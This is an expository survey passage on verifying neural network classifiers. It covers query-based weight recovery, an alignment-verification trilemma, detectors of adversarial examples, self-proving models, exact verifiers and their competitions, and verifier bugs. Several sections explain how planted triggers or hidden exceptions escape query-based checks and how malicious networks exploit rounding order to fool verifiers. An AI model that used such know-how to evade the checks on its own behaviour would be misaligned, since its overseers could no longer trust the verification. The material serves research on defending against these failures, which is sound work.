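The four missing neurons were dead or almost dead, on for at most 1% of random inputs. No neuron was missing in the first network, so its 1.5% of disagreements presumably came from numerical errors. The random inputs were pure noise, so these percentages do not show how often the labels would agree on real images of digits or clothes.

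These networks are also tiny, whereas the ImageNet classifiers on which Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO had at least 15 million hidden units. Other work is extending recovery to more kinds of network. *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents another method of finding the signs from labels alone, with polynomial complexity. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes attacks on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but lists label-only recovery of networks with max pooling as an open problem. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, and many classifiers use it, including VGG16.

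Even on a small network, recovery may miss the part that matters to a verifier. In the network f′ above, the neuron that computes b is off everywhere except very close to z. These attacks leave out such almost-dead neurons, and a copy without this one would be the harmless network f. A white-box proof about the copy would then hold for f but not for f′.

A verifier can rule out more if it knows the architecture for certain. If the network has 64 hidden neurons and the verifier has found all 64, there are no others that could produce a hidden exception. If the verifier has also recovered the weights accurately enough, it could use them to prove properties of the whole network. But it has to trust whoever supplied the number of neurons, because unused or almost-dead neurons have no visible effect on the answers to its queries.

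### The March 2026 trilemma

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) claims more broadly that no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once, though any two of these are achievable together. An aligned system reliably pursues the objectives people intended. A verifier is general if it is complete and its certificate covers every possible input, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal gives three arguments, any one of which would be enough if valid, because each rules out the same combination of properties.

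A verifier that only submits queries can examine only finitely many inputs in limited time, so it cannot distinguish the system from another that agrees on all of those inputs and misbehaves elsewhere. This argument does not apply to a white-box verifier, such as the one in Agarwal's definition, which is given the system itself. Someone who reads the weights can learn about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if all the weights in a classifier's last layer are zero, checking that layer is enough to prove that its scores are the same for every input.

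Another argument requires two networks that give identical outputs on every input but differ internally, so that one is aligned and the other is not. This contradicts the main theorem's assumption that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The evidence that Agarwal cites mostly concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently on new inputs, so their outputs are not identical everywhere. The argument would not apply to classifiers anyway, because whether a label is correct or locally robust depends only on the labels that the network returns.

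The remaining argument does apply to classifiers, even with white-box access. Checking a ReLU network soundly and completely is NP-complete, so no method can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even for bounded sets of inputs, contrary to Agarwal's suggestion that restricting the inputs would remove the obstacle. The paper's example of a fast verifier for restricted inputs also fixes the size of the network, so it does not show that verification stays fast as networks grow. A sound verifier can run in polynomial time if it does not have to be complete.

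The trilemma overstates the limits on white-box verifiers for classifiers, which can be sound and fast for many networks if they sometimes answer "unknown". A verifier restricted to queries is more limited than the trilemma implies. Without outside knowledge, it cannot give a sound guarantee of local robustness, even if it gives up completeness and has unlimited computing time between queries.

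## Whether judging a label is easier than assigning one

When there are only two possible labels, deciding whether a label is right is no easier than choosing it. Suppose a classifier f sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and a perfect judge decides whether each of f's labels is right. If we keep the labels the judge accepts and swap the ones it rejects, every photograph gets its true label. If the judge is right about only 99% of photographs, the combination is also right about 99% of them, however bad f is. So anyone with a judge more accurate than the best existing classifier can build a better classifier that runs f and the judge once per photograph.

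This argument requires a judge that always accepts or rejects. When a verifier returns "unknown" for a label, it gives no reason to swap that label.

With K > 2 labels, a rejection leaves K − 1 candidates. Suppose f has ten labels and is right 80% of the time. If we replace each rejected label with a random choice from the other nine, a perfect judge raises the accuracy only to about 82%. If we can instead ask the judge about any label, nine verdicts are enough to find the right one. A verifier that can judge every classifier allows this, because we can give it a classifier that always returns "cat", then one that always returns "dog", and so on. This works less well with an imperfect judge. With 1,000 labels and a 1% chance of accepting each wrong one, the judge would accept about ten wrong labels for every photograph.

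### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A detector of adversarial examples can reject a suspicious input without knowing the right label, but Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is limited. Here, a detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on an input x at distance ε if it gives x the true label and, for every input within ε of x, either returns that label or rejects the input.

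From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. To label an input z, which an attacker may have changed, it does the following:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it does not reject, and return the detector's label for that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

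Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x to a point z at most ε/2 away.

- If the detector labels z, the label is right, because z is within ε of x.
- If the detector rejects z, there is always something for the search to find. The original input x is within ε/2 of z, and the detector does not reject x.
- The search may find a different input, w. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to w, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector's label for w must therefore be right as well.

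The new classifier thus returns the true label for every z within ε/2 of x. The proof does not use the detector's weights, and it holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. It does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy that inequality.

Error-correcting codes can also detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies of a bit but can correct only one.

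Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input z that has a different label from some input within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to z, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. If the detector accepts z, this halfway point has the same label as z. It also has the true label of x, because the classifier is robust at ε/2, so z has the right label. Apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance, robust detection and robust classification are equally hard.

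If the detector mislabels or rejects an unattacked input, it is not robust on that input, and the theorem guarantees nothing there. If the detector is not robust on 10% of inputs, the new classifier may also fail on up to 10%. A detector that rejects everything is not robust on any input, so its existence does not imply a perfect classifier.

Selective classification counts withholding a wrong label as a success, but Tramèr's definition counts it as a failure, so the theorem hardly restricts cautious verifiers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's strictest rule accepted only 26% of a ResNet-50's labels on ImageNet. Even if no attack could defeat that rule, the theorem would imply only a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of at most 26%, which would be unsurprising.

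### Fourteen published detectors

The search in its second step makes the new classifier far too slow to use. Even a small region contains too many images to check one by one, and when the detector is a neural network, nobody knows an efficient way to search them all reliably.

But the construction uses the detector as it is and needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. We therefore have good reason to doubt a detector's results if they imply a classifier far better than any known, even if that classifier would be very slow. For example, a claim that a detector is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 should be as surprising as the same claim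 for a classifier at 4/255. The best classifier at that distance, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

This tests plausibility and does not show that detectors are useless. A detector may run quickly even though the equivalent classifier cannot, and it covers attacks twice as large as those the classifier covers.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave no single figure for robust accuracy, Tramèr added the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors, and subtracted the total from 100%. This may understate a detector's claim, because one image can count towards more than one rate. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the result implied a better classifier than the best one known. The table shows eight of the 16 results:

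| Dataset | Distance ε | Detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 (L∞) | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 (L∞) | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
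| ImageNet | 2/255 (L∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

The last two rows are for the two detectors that passed. The 99% claim on MNIST is for LID, the older method that Katz and colleagues compared with DEM. The table leaves out a result for MNIST attacks with an L2 length of up to 8.9. A length of 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which the detector should accept.

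These implausible results arose mainly because most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks, not attacks designed to defeat the detector. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of worst-case performance, but a paper that claimed only to detect the attacks it tested would not be claiming that much. Still, other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks, as the test would have predicted. DEM passes the test, because its ResNet results imply a robust accuracy of only about 55% at a distance of 0.0025, and classifiers had already reached 85% at three times that distance.

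Results for methods that mathematically prove robustness closely match the theorem. One certified classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector on 37% at 8/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr considers the theorem less informative here because, with unlimited computing time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the given distance.

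### Replies and later detectors

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector can reject any altered input without penalty, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejections can cause problems, since a person may have to take over if a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign. They tested a detector called CCAT on MNIST with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's definition. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. An attacker could therefore shut the system down with almost invisible changes.

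They propose a penalty for rejection that is highest for unaltered inputs and falls as the change grows. Their detector uses PGD to search for a nearby input with a different label, and rejects the original input if it finds one. This resembles Tramèr's converse construction, but with a quick search instead of an exhaustive one, though PGD requires white-box access. On CIFAR-10, under attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, it had a robust accuracy of about 57% at 8/255 by Tramèr's definition. This passes the plausibility test, since classifiers had already reached 79% at half that distance.

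A smoothness bound can replace the search. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of size ε can shift the gap between two scores by at most 2Lε. Before the attack, the original label scored at least as high as the new one, so the new label can lead by at most 2Lε afterwards. A detector that rejects every input with a lead of 2Lε or less will therefore catch every successful attack of that size. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues base their detectors on this idea in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), having judged that Tramèr's construction requires too much computation to deploy.

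However, correct labels may also have small leads. For ordinary networks, the known values of L are too large to be useful, so the detectors use the weights to estimate L separately for each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested, but the estimate was high enough for a formal guarantee in only 62% to 82% of cases. At an L2 distance of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training cut this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Even then, the detector implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at most 68% at a distance of 0.25. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 66% at 0.85, so this detector passes the test too.

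Published detectors can also be fragile for mundane reasons. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector, and found that its performance depended too much on its settings, and even on the operating system and deep learning software.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) have since compared detection with mitigation, in which the system must give a good answer despite the attack. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, they prove that the two are equivalent for classification when the attacker and defender both have limited resources. The equivalence does not extend to generative tasks, such as writing text, where many outputs can be right. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, there is a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, so recognising an attack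 can be harder than answering well.

An October 2026 revision of the same paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that a defence that does extra computation after it sees the input can be stronger than every fixed model published in advance. The paper uses this result to explain why generative tasks behave differently, so the result does not refute Tramèr's premise that extra computing time does little for robustness in the case of image labels. But it is a reason to treat a failed plausibility test as grounds for suspicion rather than proof of an error.

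Judging an input can also take much less work than learning to classify. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives an example with decision trees, which label an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose someone has planted an exception that affects very few inputs. A tree can single out so few inputs only through a long series of tests, so the defender can count the tests applied to an input and reject it if there are too many. This requires no labelled examples, whereas methods for learning such trees generally need many. However, the defender must be able to read the tree, and the method detects planted exceptions, not ordinary mistakes.

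### Answers that come with a proof

Judging is much easier when the right answer has a formal definition and the system has to supply evidence. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to convince a simple program, V, that each answer is right. People write V by hand and prove that it works. The method is based on interactive proofs, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s:

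1. The model receives an input x and returns an answer y.
2. V sends the model a question, which may depend on chance and on everything exchanged so far, and the model replies. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
3. V accepts or rejects the answer.

V must satisfy two conditions for every possible input. Completeness means that some prover, the party that answers V's questions, can always get V to accept the right answer. Soundness means that if y is wrong, no prover can get V to accept it with probability greater than s, a small number fixed in advance. Soundness must hold even against a prover that knows V's code and has unlimited computing power, so it does not depend on the model's weights.

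V therefore needs only black-box access. It still works if the model has a hidden exception like the one in the network f′, because it checks only the answer it is given, not how the model behaves on other inputs. If the model gives a wrong answer at the exceptional point z, V accepts that answer with probability at most s.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. As proof, the model supplies two more whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and V makes two checks:

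- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53, so the supplied numbers produce the claimed answer.
- 53 divides both 212 and 159.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 1 × 212 − 1 × 159, which is 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The second check shows that 53 is a common divisor. If the model output 51, V would reject because 51 does not divide 212. If it output 1, which divides both, it would need integers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1. None exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 53. So s is zero in this case, and V needs no questions and only a few steps of arithmetic.

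They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Answers that V accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers with valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice with V's verdicts as feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

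Training the model on V's verdicts took more than a month on one graphics processor. Runs that showed the model the first few steps of the standard method for finding the two extra numbers took about 75 minutes each. The model learned to prove answers even for some pairs that need more steps than it had seen.

V never accepts a wrong answer, so the last column is its coverage. A rejection is much less informative. In the second row, V rejected 39.7% of answers, but only 1.2% of all answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right and lacked only a valid proof. V's "reject" is closer to what other verifiers call "unknown".

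This is also why such verifiers do not contradict the argument about two labels. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. Some of these questions are thought to be far too hard for V to answer alone. But if V rejects "yes", we can't conclude that the answer is "no", because the model may have failed to prove a correct "yes". V can judge with little computation because the prover does the harder computation needed to find the evidence.

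The guarantee also holds when the data changes, unlike an error bound from labelled examples. The 96% is an average over pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, and on other pairs the model may prove fewer of its answers. V would then accept fewer answers, but it would still accept no wrong ones.

Each task needs its own V, and in these experiments each task also had its own trained model. Models that write mathematical proofs for a checker such as Lean fit the same scheme, because the checker tests every step against fixed rules.

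This does not work for photographs. Proving V sound requires showing that its checks can succeed only when the answer meets a formal definition of correctness, and nobody has a formal definition of which pictures show a dog. If another network's label served as the definition, a proof would show only that the two networks agree.

Some researchers replace the hand-written V with a judge that needs no formal definition. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains both the verifier and the prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who reviews a language model's answer and may make mistakes. Either kind of judge could examine a label such as "dog". But without a definition, nobody can prove that the judge will reject a wrong label whichever prover defends it. The rate of false accepts then has to be estimated from tests on inputs with known labels, and a prover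 outside those tests may be more persuasive.

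## Exact verification when the weights are known

A verifier that can read a network's weights can calculate what the network does throughout a region instead of sampling points from it. The argument about the unqueried region no longer applies, because the calculation includes the extra neurons that gave f′ its hidden exception.

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two labels, A and B. The hidden neurons are

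h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Label A gets the score h₁ + h₂ and label B always gets the score 1, so A leads by

m = h₁ + h₂ − 1

At the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons equal 1, so m is 1 and the network returns A. Suppose we want to prove that it returns A whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest method, interval bounds, works forward through the network:

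1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and so is the difference x₁ − x₂.
2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The total h₁ + h₂ is therefore between 1.6 and 2.4, and m is between 0.6 and 1.4.

Since m is always positive, the network returns A for every input in the region. This proof covers infinitely many inputs using only a few additions.

The interval is wider than necessary because the method lets h₁ and h₂ take their lowest values at the same input, but h₁ is lowest when x₂ is −0.1 and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is 0.1. Exact reasoning keeps the formulas for h₁ and h₂, so x₂ cancels when they are added, leaving h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. Therefore m = 2x₁ − 1, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2.

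### Bounds and branching

On a larger region, the loss of precision can prevent a proof. Let x₁ range from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from −0.8 to 0.8. Each hidden neuron is now between 0 and 2.2, so interval bounds place m between −1 and 3.4, and the verifier would have to answer "unknown". It can make progress by treating each neuron's on and off states as separate cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Lead of label A | Smallest lead |
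|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ − 1 | 0.2 |
| Negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ − 1 | Above 0.2 |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Above 0.2 |
| Negative | Negative | Impossible, because 2x₁ would be negative | None |

Branch-and-bound automates the process of checking whether label A wins in every possible case. The verifier computes bounds for the whole input region. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and computes tighter bounds for each part. It drops the parts it has settled and keeps splitting the others until it proves that A wins everywhere, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

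Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, h₁ + h₂ is at least 2x₁, which proves a lead of at least 0.2 without any splitting. Linear bound propagation extends this idea to large networks. For each neuron that could be on or off, it draws one straight line below the ReLU function and one above it, then combines the lines from all the layers into a bound that depends only on the inputs. The choice of lines affects how tight this bound is. ReLU(z) is also never less than 0, but using 0 as the lower line in the example would prove only that the lead is at least −1, which is useless. A leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors.

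### Hard cases and the ACAS Xu networks

If 300 neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds can rule out huge numbers of them at once, but probably not on every network, because exact verification is NP-complete.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short proof that exact verification is hard. The proof starts with a logical formula that has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "variable 1 is true" or "variable 2 is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. Wurm builds a ReLU network with 4n + 2m + 1 neurons that counts how many clauses an input of 0s (false) and 1s (true) satisfies. Inputs with other values never score higher than the 0s and 1s they round to, so the output can reach m only if some assignment of the variables satisfies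 every clause. A verifier that could always decide this quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

However, the worst cases may not be typical. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from logical formulas in a similar way, with up to 100 variables, and three white-box tools solved them all. Fifty of the networks had a violation. SobolBox, which uses only queries, found 10 of these violations and gave 33 wrong answers.

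In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result and presented Reluplex, an early exact verifier. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. They tested it on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system, which advise an aircraft whether to turn. Each network has five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed.

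Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can partly specify the correct output. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof that the network meets this requirement rules out one kind of wrong label, not just an unstable one.

Early verification times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems in the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The network met the requirement in 139 problems and broke it in 47. Measuring how often a network breaks a requirement is harder than finding out whether it ever does. Exact counting, a white-box alternative to RoMA, did not finish on any of the five networks that Levy and colleagues tried.

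### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 competition compared seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. On the main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. But 1,080 of these problems concerned very small networks that classify sentences. The table shows its results on a selection of main and additional benchmarks:

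| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Property proved | Violation found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
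| Digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear calculation besides ReLU, and their benchmark excludes problems that a quick method could prove or a strong attack could break. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems are also filtered, so these percentages do not show how many ordinary images the tool could verify. The developers of α,β-CROWN created all three benchmarks.

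SobolBox, which works without the weights, gave 1,494 verdicts on the main benchmarks. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of up to one millionth in counterexamples, they counted 437 of these verdicts as wrong, compared with none for α,β-CROWN. Access to the weights does not guarantee soundness, however. NNV, which has that access, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and 19 of them were wrong by the same count. For larger networks, NNV can use a version of conformal prediction that provides only probabilistic guarantees.

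α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers had created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then bound propagation without branching, came ninth. The competition also adopted a more expressive specification language. Unlike the old version, the new one can express requirements that compare several runs of a network or several networks, and it allows nonlinear arithmetic.

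### Searching for a planted trigger

The buyer of a network may want to know whether its supplier planted a trigger, such as a small patch that makes the network give a chosen label to any image containing it. Wurm studies triggers that occupy fixed positions in the input and take their values from a finite list.

To check robustness, a verifier must decide whether every input in a region gets a certain label. To find a trigger, it must decide whether there is a patch for which every input carrying that patch gets the chosen label. Even if it guesses the right patch, it must still verify that the patch works on every input. Wurm proves that trigger detection is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above the complexity class of robustness checking. So no method can always detect triggers correctly with only polynomially many robustness checks, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe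 to be different are the same.

Trying every possible patch is feasible only if there are few of them. A black-and-white 3-by-3-pixel patch has 512 possible versions, while a 10-by-10 patch has about 10³⁰.

Wurm's theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, unlike the result of Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable alterations, but it concerns only the worst case, so many real triggers may still be easy to find. Practical detectors usually let the pixel values vary continuously, so that gradients can guide the search. Wurm shows that this can make a harmless network look as if it has a trigger, because the search can use a value of one half when the only permitted values are 0 and 1. This may explain why such detectors sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. It is still unknown whether the continuous version is as hard as the original.

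### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported that it had proved every problem in the transformer benchmark. The claim later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an outside solver. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of these problems, so comparing answers could not expose the error.

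*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on problems with known violations. Its 26 networks contain 206 counterexamples that standard attacks usually miss, so a verifier that reports a proof for any problem with a known counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and even α,β-CROWN.

The 2025 competition used a version with 50 problems, all of which had violations. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found a violation in all 50. CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 problems and NeuralSAT for 12, and the main scoring gave both tools points for them. The alternative scoring, which allowed for small rounding differences, counted 18 more errors for CORA and 12 more for NeuralSAT than the main scoring did.

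Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested five leading verifiers on networks mathematically proven to be robust. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in one tool's code. Known answers are especially useful for hard problems, because the competition otherwise treats a network as robust if no tool finds a counterexample.

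One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, much as V checked greatest common divisors. A bug in the verifier would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee. Zhou and colleagues point out that only certain verifiers can do this so far, but Kaulen and colleagues want the competition to require it eventually.

The 2026 competition also tightened its rules on counterexamples. Previously, a small tolerance could make a network that met its specification appear to violate it. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool avoids a penalty, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

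### Errors between the proof and the running program

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because rounding makes results depend on the order of the calculation. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store, so a computer that rounds down calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and a processor that does many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

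*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the output of the deployed program. Its experiments used malicious networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help unless the deployed network used it too.

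If a network wasn't built to mislead the verifier, rounding errors are probably most likely to change its label when the top two scores are very close. In the network worked by hand, ordinary rounding errors could not overturn the top score's lead of 0.8. But Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer and not on another.

To cover the deployed program, a verifier would have to allow for every order of calculation the hardware might use, which takes much more computation. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known limit.

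The weights may also change after verification. Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory, and some energy-saving chips store weights only approximately. Wurm shows that allowing for such changes makes verification much harder. If a network has no ReLU and every neuron passes on its value unchanged, a verifier can check the network's properties quickly by solving linear inequalities. If the weights may vary within narrow ranges, finding a violation becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations has a real solution. The problem becomes harder because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown neuron value, while existing exact verifiers depend on the weights being constants. Making the ranges narrower does not remove the difficulty.

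### Prophecy: proved rules and measured rules

White-box access can also help check whether a particular label is right. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe Prophecy, a tool that runs a network on many labelled examples and records either the values of its hidden neurons or which of them are on. It then trains a decision tree on these records and extracts rules that link patterns in the neurons to properties of the output.

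Prophecy can use Marabou to try to prove the rules that concern the network's label, within a box of inputs around the examples that fit each rule. On a network for MNIST digits, it proved in 15 seconds that every input in the box that fits a certain rule gets the label 5. The rule covers 4,332 training images, but it may have left little to prove. It applies to a layer of ten neurons that appear to be the scores for the ten digits, and it requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and every other score except that for 9 to be below 1,779. Marabou would then only have had to compare the scores for 5 and 9.

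A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer and was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Prophecy had ruled out six of the other nine labels, and Marabou had timed out on the remaining three. Even a complete proof would show only that the network labels inputs satisfying the rule as 2, not that they are pictures of a 2.

Other rules predict whether the network's label is correct. For each new input, Prophecy uses them to mark the label as correct, incorrect or uncertain, which corresponds to accept, reject or unknown. It cannot prove these rules, because the true label is known only for the labelled examples. It keeps only rules that were right on all the training images they covered, so their success on those images is little evidence that they work on new ones. One rule for detecting mistakes on MNIST caught 30% of the network's mistakes on the test images, and 20% of the images the rule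 flagged were classified correctly.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, an image-and-text model, using photographs of cars and trucks. Among the test images that fitted the rule for correct labels, 67.0% were labelled correctly. But their figures imply that the test set contained 100 correct labels and 49 wrong ones, so accepting every label would have been right 67.1% of the time. The rule for wrong labels identified only 4 of the 49.

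Developers could still get a binomial bound on the monitor's false accepts by testing it on fresh labelled examples, as with Ayoub and colleagues' verifier. Access to the neurons might then help the monitor accept more correct labels.

### The label and the physical world

Even when the weights are known, proving that an image classifier is robust doesn't show that its label is correct. But white-box tools can also prove that a network meets some useful requirements that don't involve the true label. For example, regulators may require that a credit applicant's risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this is as hard as checking robustness, and that existing tools can do it once someone translates the requirement into a form they accept. A network that meets the requirement may still misjudge an individual applicant.

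Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others have proposed extending formal proofs to the behaviour of AI systems in the physical world. They would build formal models of the relevant parts of the world and prove that a system will be safe within them. The main objection is that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and a physical machine may not match it. For example, engineers used formal verification to guarantee that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but the guarantee did not cover short circuits, faulty transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

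Accurate models of the world may also be infeasible. To prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the machine delivered is the one the proof describes, which users of an online service usually cannot do.

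Defenders of the proposals reply that this objection is to a broader claim than theirs, since they don't plan to prove that arbitrary DNA is harmless. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

This answers the objection about modelling well, because comparing a DNA sequence with a list doesn't require simulating the human body. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would still pass, just as a stable but wrong label passes a robustness check. Narrowing the specification also doesn't show that a particular synthesiser matches its design, so someone would still have to inspect the machine.
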